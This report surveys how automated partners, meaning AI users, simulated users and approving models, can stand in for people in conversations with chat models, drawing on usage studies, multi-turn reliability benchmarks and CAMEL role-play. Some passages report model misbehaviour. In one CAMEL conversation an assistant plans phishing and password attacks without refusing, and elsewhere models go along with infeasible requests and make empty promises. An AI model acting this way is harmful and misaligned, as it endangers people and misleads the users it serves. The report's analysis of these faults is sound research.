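# Replacing the human side of a conversation with a language model: automated partners, their reliability and their oversight

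## What people contribute to a conversation with a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer messages in a conversation, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A person writes a message, the model answers, and they continue until the person has what they wanted or gives up. A turn is one message by one side, together with whatever that side does before sending it.

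The model's side of a conversation can involve a good deal of work. Developers connect chat models to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the tool runs, its output joins the text of the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. A chat model with tools is usually called an agent. The best-studied agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software. Whoever runs the model can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the conversation begins and the person typing often never sees.

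After a language model finishes its turn, someone has to reply for the conversation to continue. The question of whether a second model could do this goes back, in this form, to *CAMEL* (2023), a paper on chat models that work through a task by talking to each other. Answering it requires some idea of what the person contributes to the conversation.

### Six jobs

For example, the owner of a small web shop asks a coding agent to fix the sales tax on foreign orders. Over an afternoon she does six jobs, though she would probably describe them as one.

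1. Setting the goal. She writes that customers in Norway pay the wrong tax and that the total at checkout should match her accountant's figure.
2. Supplying missing information. The agent can read the shop's code but not the accountant's email about rounding, so she pastes it in.
3. Choosing the next step. The agent finds two possible repairs, a new formula or a paid tax service, and she picks the formula.
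4. Correcting. The new formula taxes gift cards, which it should not, and she points this out.
5. Permitting actions. Before the agent writes to the live database it shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow the action, and she clicks yes.
6. Ending the work. She places a test order, looks at the total and decides that the job is done.

In practice, people often do several of these jobs in one message. Someone who writes "No, the first one, and leave gift cards alone" is making a choice, supplying a fact and correcting an error. Permission differs from the other jobs because it depends on who the person is. A stranger with the right facts could correct the formula but could not authorise changes to the shop's database.

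People already leave some of these contributions to the model they are working with, without involving a second model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

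A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, sometimes over a hundred. The average rose to about 16 actions per round when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. So the person mostly contributes the goal, the choice of approach and the final judgment of the result, and the model makes nearly a third of even those decisions. These figures probably understate the shop owner's part, because they come from transcripts, which leave out everything she decided before she started typing.

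### The human bottleneck

All six jobs take a person's time, expertise and attention. The human bottleneck is the resulting limit on how much work the model can get done.

Time is the easiest contribution to see. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to a Fortune article on the same study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

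Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post by a writer on software and its failures, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This omission matters because an idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee, and a high share of waiting is expected when the model works quickly and the person has other things to do. The 80% figure shows which side is slower, but not how much useful work the company would gain if something else answered the agents faster.

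Hours worked overstate how much attention people can give each agent, because one person now supervises several. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff respond by building tools to see what the agents are doing and by supervising chains of them, which the study calls "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Some of the labour that automation removed has returned as supervision. Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells these agents and pushes its staff to use them, and few other workplaces will look like this yet.

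Expertise would be the hardest human contribution for an automated stand-in to fake. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of coding sessions, Claude rated each user's command of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating had little to do with job title. An accountant who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written Python. Claude responded to a typical novice prompt with about five actions and 600 words of output, and to a typical expert prompt with 12 actions and 3,200 words.

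Novice sessions also met the researchers' strictest measure of success less often, at 15%, compared with 28–33% for sessions that Claude rated intermediate or higher. That measure required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most of the benefit.

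The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, from people in similar occupations, which addresses the worry that experts choose easier tasks. It is harder to rule out that a smooth session may make its user look more expert than she is, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one of its signs of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The direction of the result is still believable, so a replacement that knows no more about the shop's tax rules than a novice will probably get a novice's results.

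### Automated partners

An automated partner is any model or program that does one of the six jobs in a person's place. Two kinds look almost identical because both are chat models that write the messages a person would normally write, and people who build them often confuse the two.

An AI user gives instructions to get a task done, so it is good if the task is done correctly. For example, if the task is to calculate a shop's tax and the result is right, it doesn't matter that no human would write such patient, complete and well-ordered messages.

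A simulated user is meant to behave as a real person would, usually so that developers can test or train an assistant before customers use it. Real customers forget the order number, change their minds, misread the question and leave. A simulated user that does none of this will make a weak assistant look strong. Clarity, persistence and knowing what information the assistant needs make an AI user useful, but they are faults in a simulated user unless the people it represents have them too.

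Other automated partners do a narrower part of the work. The simplest is a script that sends the same message, such as an instruction to continue, each time the model stops. A reviewer is a model or program that examines the result and reports any faults back to the model. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task among other models, called subagents. An approving model answers approval prompts in the person's place. A termination condition is a rule that ends the conversation, such as a limit on the number of turns.

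### How often people step in

How much automated partners have to do depends on how often people intervene now, and for what. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of data. The first consists of whole sessions from Claude Code. The second is a sample of 998,481 individual tool requests from the public API, which other companies use to build their own products on Claude. The API sample covers a far wider range of uses, but the researchers could not reliably join its requests into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from inspecting the data by hand, so they had Claude assign the labels and checked them against internal data where they could.

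Anthropic timed each of the model's turns in Claude Code, from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the user base doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of users, and because people moved from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

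The rise stayed smooth even when new models came out. The researchers take this as a sign that the models could already work alone for longer than people let them. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that turn length is an imprecise measure. Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten a turn, and harder tasks lengthen it. The median does show that in ordinary use the person is needed again in under a minute.

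Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and their success. Engineers who work for the model's maker know the model's behavior unusually well, so the drop in interventions may be due as much to them as to the model.

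As people gain experience, they do less of one of the six jobs, permitting, and more of another, correcting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

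Part of this has more mundane explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so a beginner who has never opened the settings will look cautious. Experienced users may bring harder tasks. The sample covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who completed 750 sessions in the months that followed was a very heavy user, whose habits quite possibly differed from other users' from the first day.

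The API data show a similar pattern. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool requests on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. Supervision decreases as tasks get more complex, at least when measured by whether a person looks at each action.

These are one company's products, and software work accounts for nearly half of the API requests and almost all of Claude Code's. Software is also unusually easy to check, because one can run it. A lawyer or doctor who hands work to an agent may have to think nearly as much to check the result as to produce it, and might not relax their oversight as programmers have.

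OpenAI's figures come from longer tasks, which are no longer rare. Its *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. This is compatible with Anthropic's median turn of 45 seconds, since OpenAI's figure counts users who tried such a task and Anthropic's counts every turn, including trivial ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the company's own research staff. It reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and the agent may have run for much less time. An agent did the classifying, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine.

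In the range where an automated partner would save the most time, successful work had usually involved help. OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports its figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents managed 79% of the assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate,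 which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. The November shares are also not directly comparable with September's figure, because they are percentages of all tasks, while September's was a percentage of successful tasks only.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, and agents remain weak at research judgment and at planning experiments. The person who decides whether the work is done therefore has to be able to recognize such mistakes.

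The division between people and models has begun to blur a little even in goal-setting, the job one would have expected to stay human longest. The researchers who handled pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, Infobae reports. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The evidence is thin because it consists of recollections from a few teams inside the company that makes Codex.

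### Why the model stops and why people interrupt

The number of interventions shows how often a person is needed, but the reasons for them matter more to anyone who wants to replace that person. To identify those reasons, Anthropic's February study used Claude to read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions, describe why each pause or interruption happened, and group similar reasons. The researchers then merged some closely related groups and tidied the names.

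The first three columns of the table below restate those results and match each reason to one of the six jobs. The last column is this report's interpretation, not Anthropic's. It sorts the reasons by who could have dealt with them, based only on the wording of the labels, so a reader with the transcripts might well sort them differently.

| Reason | Share | Job | Who could deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
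| Model stops: to offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Choosing the next step | Another model if the question is technical; otherwise the person |
| Model stops: to gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Supplying information | Mostly a tool |
| Model stops: to clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Setting the goal | The person |
| Model stops: to request missing credentials or access | 12% | Permitting | The person |
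| Model stops: to get approval before acting | 11% | Permitting | The person, or a partner with delegated authority |
| Person interrupts: to supply technical context or corrections | 32% | Supplying information, correcting | Divided |
| Person interrupts: model slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Correcting, ending | Mostly a program |
| Person interrupts: has enough help to go on alone | 7% | Ending | The person |
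| Person interrupts: wants to take the next step personally | 7% | Choosing the next step, ending | The person |
| Person interrupts: to change requirements | 5% | Setting the goal | The person |

Under this sorting, only the diagnostics, 21% of the model's stops, could go to a machine without much argument. Vague requests, missing access and approvals make up 36% and belong to the person. In another 35%, the model offers a choice, and who could answer depends on the question. A second model or a test could establish which of two libraries runs faster, but whether the shop should pay a monthly fee for a tax service depends on the owner's money and how much she minds the risk. A tool or another model might therefore handle between about a fifth and just over half of the stops, depending on how those choices divide.

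Interruptions are harder to sort, because the five listed reasons cover only 68% of them. A timer can handle a run that hangs, but judging whether a run is "excessive" requires some idea of how much is enough, which a budget in tokens or minutes only approximates.

Several human contributions that look easy to automate are harder than they seem. A model generally asks a person for test results because it has no access to the place where the fault appears, such as a customer's phone. Giving it access would make the question unnecessary, but someone may have withheld that access on purpose. The same problem arises with passwords. A program can supply one instantly, but the shop owner still has to decide whether the model should have it, even if she does so in advance.

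The shares also give equal weight to trivial and serious questions, so an approval decision that keeps the agent from wiping the order history counts the same as a choice between two shades of blue. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the tool requests in the API sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a wrong answer from a stand-in would do the most harm in those cases.

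The table also doesn't show whether the model stopped at the right moments. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as some awareness of uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or miss necessary ones, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the count. An automated partner that answers every question promptly would hide both faults, because no person would be there to notice that a question was needless or missing.

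That leaves context and corrections, the most common reason for interrupting. Some of the missing context is in files that a better search would find, and a reviewer running tests could catch some of the errors. Only the person knows the rest. A second chat model in the shop owner's place knows no more about her gift cards than the first does, so if the first asks about them, the second can only guess, very likely in a confident tone. She can write down the gift-card rule before the work begins, but not a requirement that occurs to her only when she sees the first result.

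## Specifying the task before the conversation starts

The shop owner never mentioned gift cards, so her request was an underspecified task, one whose first message leaves out information needed to solve it. This causes little trouble while she is at her keyboard, because she can add the rule when the agent gets it wrong. An automated partner in her place can only pass on what she told it, look things up or guess.

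No search will find a preference that the shop owner has never told anyone. Suppose the new formula leaves a small rounding difference on each order, and someone has to decide whether the shop or the customer pays it. A model can guess what most shop owners would want, and may often be right, but the agent receives the guess in the same form as a fact and builds on it.

Having a model flesh out the task beforehand doesn't solve this, because the details it adds are its own. CAMEL includes such a step, a "task specifier" that turns a rough idea into a detailed assignment. People also leave things out, even when they have the whole task in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

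### When the requirements arrive in pieces

Laban and colleagues' own study covers a milder problem, in which the model gets all the information it needs but not all at once. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing tool calls, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. They split each instruction into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail.

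Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The assistant was free to answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards, so on most tasks the assistant could try several times. The researchers ran 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each setting, which produced over 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces.

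In their introduction, Laban and colleagues report that performance fell from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the original score. Their abstract instead gives an average drop of 39%, which they calculated by averaging the relative losses for each model on each task, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. For example, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths, a loss of 21 points or 23%, and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries, a loss of 13 points or 50%.

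The introduction doesn't explain where the 90% comes from. No model averaged 90% over all six tasks, so the figure probably describes the stronger models on tasks with a right answer. For those tasks, the 25-point drop is more useful because it means about one task in four goes from success to failure.

A model's average score can fall because the model can no longer do certain tasks, or because it does the same tasks less consistently. To separate the two, the researchers compared each model's ten scores on the same instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly the model's best run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

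For example, two models can both average 60% over ten instructions. One always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60% and its unreliability is zero. The other solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude is 90% and its unreliability is 90 points.

The models in the study were closer to the second case. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%, and the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Reducing the randomness of the output helped little. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. Someone who tests an automated partner on two or three conversations could easily misjudge it.

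### A snowball problem

One of the maths problems shows how a conversation goes wrong. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

In the split version, the user starts by asking "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and later gives the building rate, then the target of 60, then the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. This follows from the information given so far, but it is correct only if no snowballs melt. Once the user mentions the melting, the model should discard the 3 and start again from the net rate. It might instead adjust the old answer by reasoning that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is still wrong, because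 snowballs keep melting while Jay makes the replacements.

In the conversation logs, models do seem to build on early answers in this way. On the code and maths tasks, they scored 30.9 on average when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and conversations in which the model waits may differ in other ways, but all 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came in the last fifth than when it came in the first. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those the same models wrote from a complete instruction, probably because they still contained code left over from earlier guesses.

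Laban and colleagues found no comparable loss when they had two models translate a document a couple of sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the existing translation intact, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer to Jay's problem. The gift card exemption falls between these cases because it may take one extra line or a different formula.

### Does restating the requirements help?

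An automated partner could repeat the requirements as often as necessary. Laban and colleagues tested several versions of this. CONCAT gives the model all the shards in a single message, as a bulleted list. RECAP is a split conversation with an extra turn at the end that restates everything. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier shards with each new one. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with a right answer.

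| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one message (CONCAT) | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating earlier shards (SNOWBALL) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, full restatement at the end (RECAP) | 66.5 | 76.6 |

CONCAT nearly matches the original, here and across all 15 models (95.1% of the original score), so the rewording explains little of the loss. SNOWBALL recovers about a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o. RECAP recovers around half. In both of these conditions the model eventually has the complete list, as in CONCAT, but its own earlier answers are still in the conversation.

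An automated partner that holds the full brief (the written description of the task) should send all of it in the first message. In a smaller experiment with two models, even splitting an instruction into two parts caused the problem. If a new requirement turns up halfway, restating everything helps, but it is probably better to start a new conversation with the corrected brief. Laban and colleagues give human users the same advice. Starting over is easy with a maths problem but much harder when an agent has already changed forty files. The new conversation then also needs an account of the work so far.

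The simulated user in this study was a very cooperative model. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that simulation errors hurt the assistant in less than 2% of them. They think real conversations go worse, because real people sometimes give up or never supply the missing detail. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that real conversations might go better, because the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. It just supplies the next fragment, which the model often treats as confirmation, whereas a person who saw "3 hours" might reply that the snowballs melt.

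Both points are fair, and simulated users differ from people in other ways that a later section covers. But an automated partner that reads requirements off a list behaves much like the simulated user here, so the findings may apply better to automated partners than to people.

### Newer models

The models Laban and colleagues tested are now well out of date. Two of the original researchers helped test newer ones in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), where the user revealed details, revised earlier ones and switched to a related task, twice each. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, it fell only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer task. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but largely because it repeatedly used up its allowance of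 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of the original study's tasks. Its eight models, which include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.73% when the task came in one message and 55.43% when it came in pieces. The 36-point drop is as bad as any in 2025, but the size of the drop varied widely by task. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%, but on database queries GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43%.

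These averages need some caution. Two of the eight models are small, with about 8 billion parameters, and none is a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra. Five of the eight scored between 42% and 43% on the split database tasks despite their very different sizes, so something in the test itself may be holding the scores down.

The researchers also had the user propose a change and then reject it, which should not have changed the answer. Accuracy fell by a further 8 points. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so he earns $6 more. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Luna used the $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

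*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 everyday advice scenarios. In one, a beginner's Excel stock list grows, one request at a time, into a system for several shops with barcode scanning and demand forecasting, and the user then asks for a timeline of a couple of months. The models kept track of stated facts well, with pass rates of 87–96%. But when the requests had grown beyond what was feasible, the models passed only 25% of the scenarios on average, because they tended to go along with the latest request.

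Many of the failed scenarios became solvable when the researchers put everything into one prompt. A running summary raised one model's pass rate by 7.3%, but no quick fix they tried, including this one, raised the overall rate by more than 0.6%.

Training may eventually remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reproduce their single-message behaviour when a task was split across several messages, which brought them to 92–100% of their single-message performance. The newest coding models seem to cope fairly well with requirements that arrive late, but for other work it is safer to assume that the problem persists.

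### Clarifying questions

Few people will write a complete brief on the first attempt, so it helps if the agent asks about the gaps while the person is still there to answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to a vague request into three kinds: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of noticing the gap. If the person has left, stating an assumption is often the best available option, because she can find and reject it later, whereas an unnoticed gap leaves no record for her to check.

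Models are not yet good at judging when to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method, which generates several programs and asks about their differences, produces many unnecessary ones. A builder can't tell which fault an agent has by counting its questions, so *CLEAT* (2026) measures both how often an agent asks when an instruction is vague and how often it correctly judges whether a question is needed. Its trained agent asked questions for 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right judgment 84% of the time, but methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they judged correctly.

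A question is also wasted if the person can't answer it. The shop owner knows whether gift cards are taxable but probably not which version of a software library her shop uses. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that favours questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. It matched GPT-5's results on underspecified programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A simulated user answered the questions, so it is still unknown how well this works with a real shop owner.

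How much an answer helps an agent depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, completion would rise by 15.4 percentage points where the goal was unclear and by 8.0 where context was missing. Where a constraint was missing, completion would rise by only 1.2 points, though compliance with the constraints would improve by 4.5. These are estimates, not results from actual exchanges, but they make sense. An agent can finish the tax repair without knowing that gift cards are exempt, so nothing in the work prompts it to ask.

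*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a full handover. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs, each worth at least $4,000, from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agent first interviews a simulated client who knows all the requirements, while another model checks the client's replies. The researchers then copy the conversation so that one copy of the agent can build the software with no further help, while the other answers about five questions per task on what the client wants.

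GPT-6 Astra did best, producing working software on 67% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. These figures are not directly comparable, because software had to pass every test to count, whereas the question score is an average that includes half marks. If an agent gets each of five requirements right 87.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right on only about half of the tasks. Many of the failures could therefore come from misunderstanding the client rather than from a lack of programming skill. Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also built better software (a correlation of 0.89), but with so few models this may only mean that strong models are good at both.

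Li and colleagues also looked at when requirements came up in the original conversations between clients and freelancers. In conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period, so an interview before the work starts is a good use of the person's time. But nearly a third came up later, and the client in the test is better informed than most real clients because it knows everything from the start.

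### What to write down

A brief for work without the person needs a goal, constraints, permitted assumptions, a test of completion and a list of questions reserved for the person. For the tax repair, the owner might write:

- Goal: customers in Norway pay the tax that the accountant's spreadsheet gives.
- Constraints: leave gift cards untaxed, and do not change past orders or domestic prices. If the repair seems to need a new checkout system, stop and report that.
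- Permitted assumptions: use the rates on the tax authority's website, and choose any code structure that works. Note every other assumption in a file.
- Test of completion: the new formula reproduces the accountant's figures for these 20 past orders, including three with gift cards.
- Reserved questions: anything that costs money, changes what a customer pays beyond the tax itself, or touches the live database.

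Constraints need the most care, because an agent is unlikely to stop when one is missing. The brief limits the size of the job because the models in *TurnFlow* rarely objected when a project outgrew its original purpose. The brief should also contain only what currently applies. When Chen, Chen and colleagues put a whole task in one message and added a proposed change and its rejection at the end, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. If the owner considered the paid tax service and rejected it, she should delete the discussion and, if the restriction matters, write "do not use a paid service".

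The more assumptions she permits, the less often the agent has to stop and ask her, though it may never stop if she permits everything and will stop at every gap if she permits none. Asking it to record its assumptions takes almost no effort and gives her something short to read when she returns. The test should use figures that the agent did not produce, since the same misunderstanding could otherwise affect both the formula and the figures used to check it.

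An automated partner can answer from the first four parts of the brief. When a reserved question comes up, such as who pays the rounding difference, it should leave that part of the work undone, continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and keep the question for her.

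## Role-playing: one model instructs and another carries out

Even with a complete brief, someone has to break the task into instructions, read each answer and choose what comes next. *CAMEL* gives this job to a second chat model, which acts as the user while the first acts as the assistant. The models in these 2023 experiments are long obsolete, but the prompts are still worth studying because they show what went wrong when two chat models talked with no person present, and at least one later system reused their approach.

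### From an idea to a conversation

A person supplies an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, the AI user is a stock trader, and the assistant is a Python programmer. The person doesn't have to know anything about trading or programming.

The task specifier, another call to a chat model, then makes the idea concrete. Its prompt includes instructions to be "creative and imaginative" and to keep to a word limit. For the trading bot, it added a tool that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the result. The person had not mentioned social media, and no later step checks whether she wants it.

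Both models then receive a system prompt containing the task, the two roles and the rules of the conversation. In the experiments, both were gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, and differed only in their system prompts, so the one playing the stock trader had the same expertise in trading as the one playing the programmer.

The conversation runs in rounds, each with one instruction from the AI user and one solution from the assistant. Let U be the AI user and A the assistant. Iₜ and Sₜ are the instruction and the solution in round t, and Mₜ is the history of all rounds up to and including t. The next round has three steps:

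1. Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ). The AI user reads the history and writes a new instruction.
2. Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁). The assistant reads the history and the new instruction, and writes a solution.
3. Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}. The program adds the new pair to the history.

The conversation history keeps every earlier message, so a wrong answer from round two is still there in round twelve. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to build on their early mistakes.

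In the trading-bot conversation, the stock trader first tells the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for trading and for sentiment analysis (estimating whether a text is positive or negative). The programmer lists five libraries and the commands that install them. The stock trader next tells the programmer to import the libraries, and then to set up access to Twitter's data, naming the four credentials Twitter requires but giving no values. Neither model has a Twitter account, so the programmer writes code with placeholders such as "YOUR_CONSUMER_KEY" and says to replace them with real values. The stock trader then moves on to the next instruction.

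After 14 instructions, the stock trader declares the task done, but the bot doesn't work. Its last function calls execute_trade in two places, once with three values and once with seven. The latest definition of execute_trade requires all seven, so Python would stop with an error at the three-value call, before the bot had bought anything. The bot couldn't sell either, because the code that decides on trades never calculates how many shares to sell. Neither model ran the program, so neither saw an error message.

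The stock trader's instructions also differ from those of a real trader, who would probably leave the choice of libraries to the programmer and worry about how much money the bot could lose in a day, which never comes up. The researchers also tried a two-stage version, in which the stock trader first worked out a plan with a "tech lead", who then instructed the programmer. This time the stock trader asked for a decision on risk. The tech lead offered options, such as $1,000 per trade or 2% of the available capital, and advised assessing "your personal risk tolerance", though neither model had one and the person who did was not in the conversation.

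### The rules and the faults behind them

*CAMEL* describes four faults. In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user starts following them. Sometimes the assistant repeats an instruction instead of carrying it out. Sometimes it makes an empty promise, typically beginning "I will", and does nothing further. The last fault is an endless exchange of thanks or goodbyes. The models sometimes wrote that they were stuck in a loop, but they couldn't leave it because the program kept prompting each of them for a reply.

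Most of the rules in the system prompts address one of these faults. Each model receives its prompt as if its partner had written it, so "I" means the AI user in the assistant's prompt and the assistant in the AI user's prompt.

| Rule | Applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are" one role "and I am" the other | Both | Tells each model who it is and who its partner is |
| "Never flip roles!", plus "Never instruct me!" for the assistant | Both | Prevents role flipping |
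| Ask no questions | Both | Prevents role flipping, which questions can set off |
| Give one instruction at a time, with any input it needs | AI user | Keeps to a fixed format that is easy to reuse as training data |
| Begin with "Solution:" and give specifics and examples | Assistant | Prevents empty promises |
| End with "Next request" | Assistant | Keeps the conversation going |
| Decline what is impossible, immoral or illegal, and explain why | Assistant | Prevents harmful or false answers |
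| Keep instructing until the task is complete, then send only a fixed end marker | AI user | Prevents endless thanks |
| Never send the end marker unless the answers have solved the task | AI user | Prevents a premature ending |

The researchers don't identify a particular rule that prevents repeated instructions. The demand for a specific solution is probably the main defence, since a model is unlikely to begin a reply with "Solution:" and then restate the request. The prompts for coding tasks do more to prevent empty promises by requiring the simple present tense, which rules out "I will".

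The ban on questions has a serious drawback, because the assistant has to guess at anything the brief leaves out. The ban makes a little more sense when the partner is another model that doesn't have the missing information either. The researchers describe conversations in which the AI user asked the assistant to book a meeting, the assistant asked for access to the calendar, and the AI user replied that, as a language model, it had no such access. The models then lost track of the task. The researchers suggested connecting the models to real tools and data, which addresses the cause better than banning questions.

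A model may also ignore a rule in its prompt. In one published conversation, the assistant played a hacker, the user played an advanced AI, and the original idea was to "take control of the world". The assistant planned phishing and password attacks on the communication systems of eight countries and never declined an instruction, although the standard prompt told it to refuse immoral and illegal ones.

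To test whether the longer prompts helped, the researchers removed most of the rules. The shorter prompts kept the roles, the rule against swapping them and the end marker, but dropped the format for instructions and solutions. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, judged the results of the full prompts better on 75% of tasks and those of the short prompts better on 25%.

The published example is a reason for some caution about these preferences. The task was to design individual training plans for actors in violent fight scenes. The short prompts produced mostly a promise to stay in touch with the physical therapist. The full prompts produced a much longer answer that covers fitness tests, warm-ups, nutrition and rest, but it too consists almost entirely of sentences about what "I will" do, and it doesn't contain a plan for any actor.

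### When the conversation stops

The program ends a conversation when any one of five termination conditions holds:

1. The AI user gives no instruction for three rounds.
2. The assistant gives the AI user an instruction.
3. The AI user sends the end marker.
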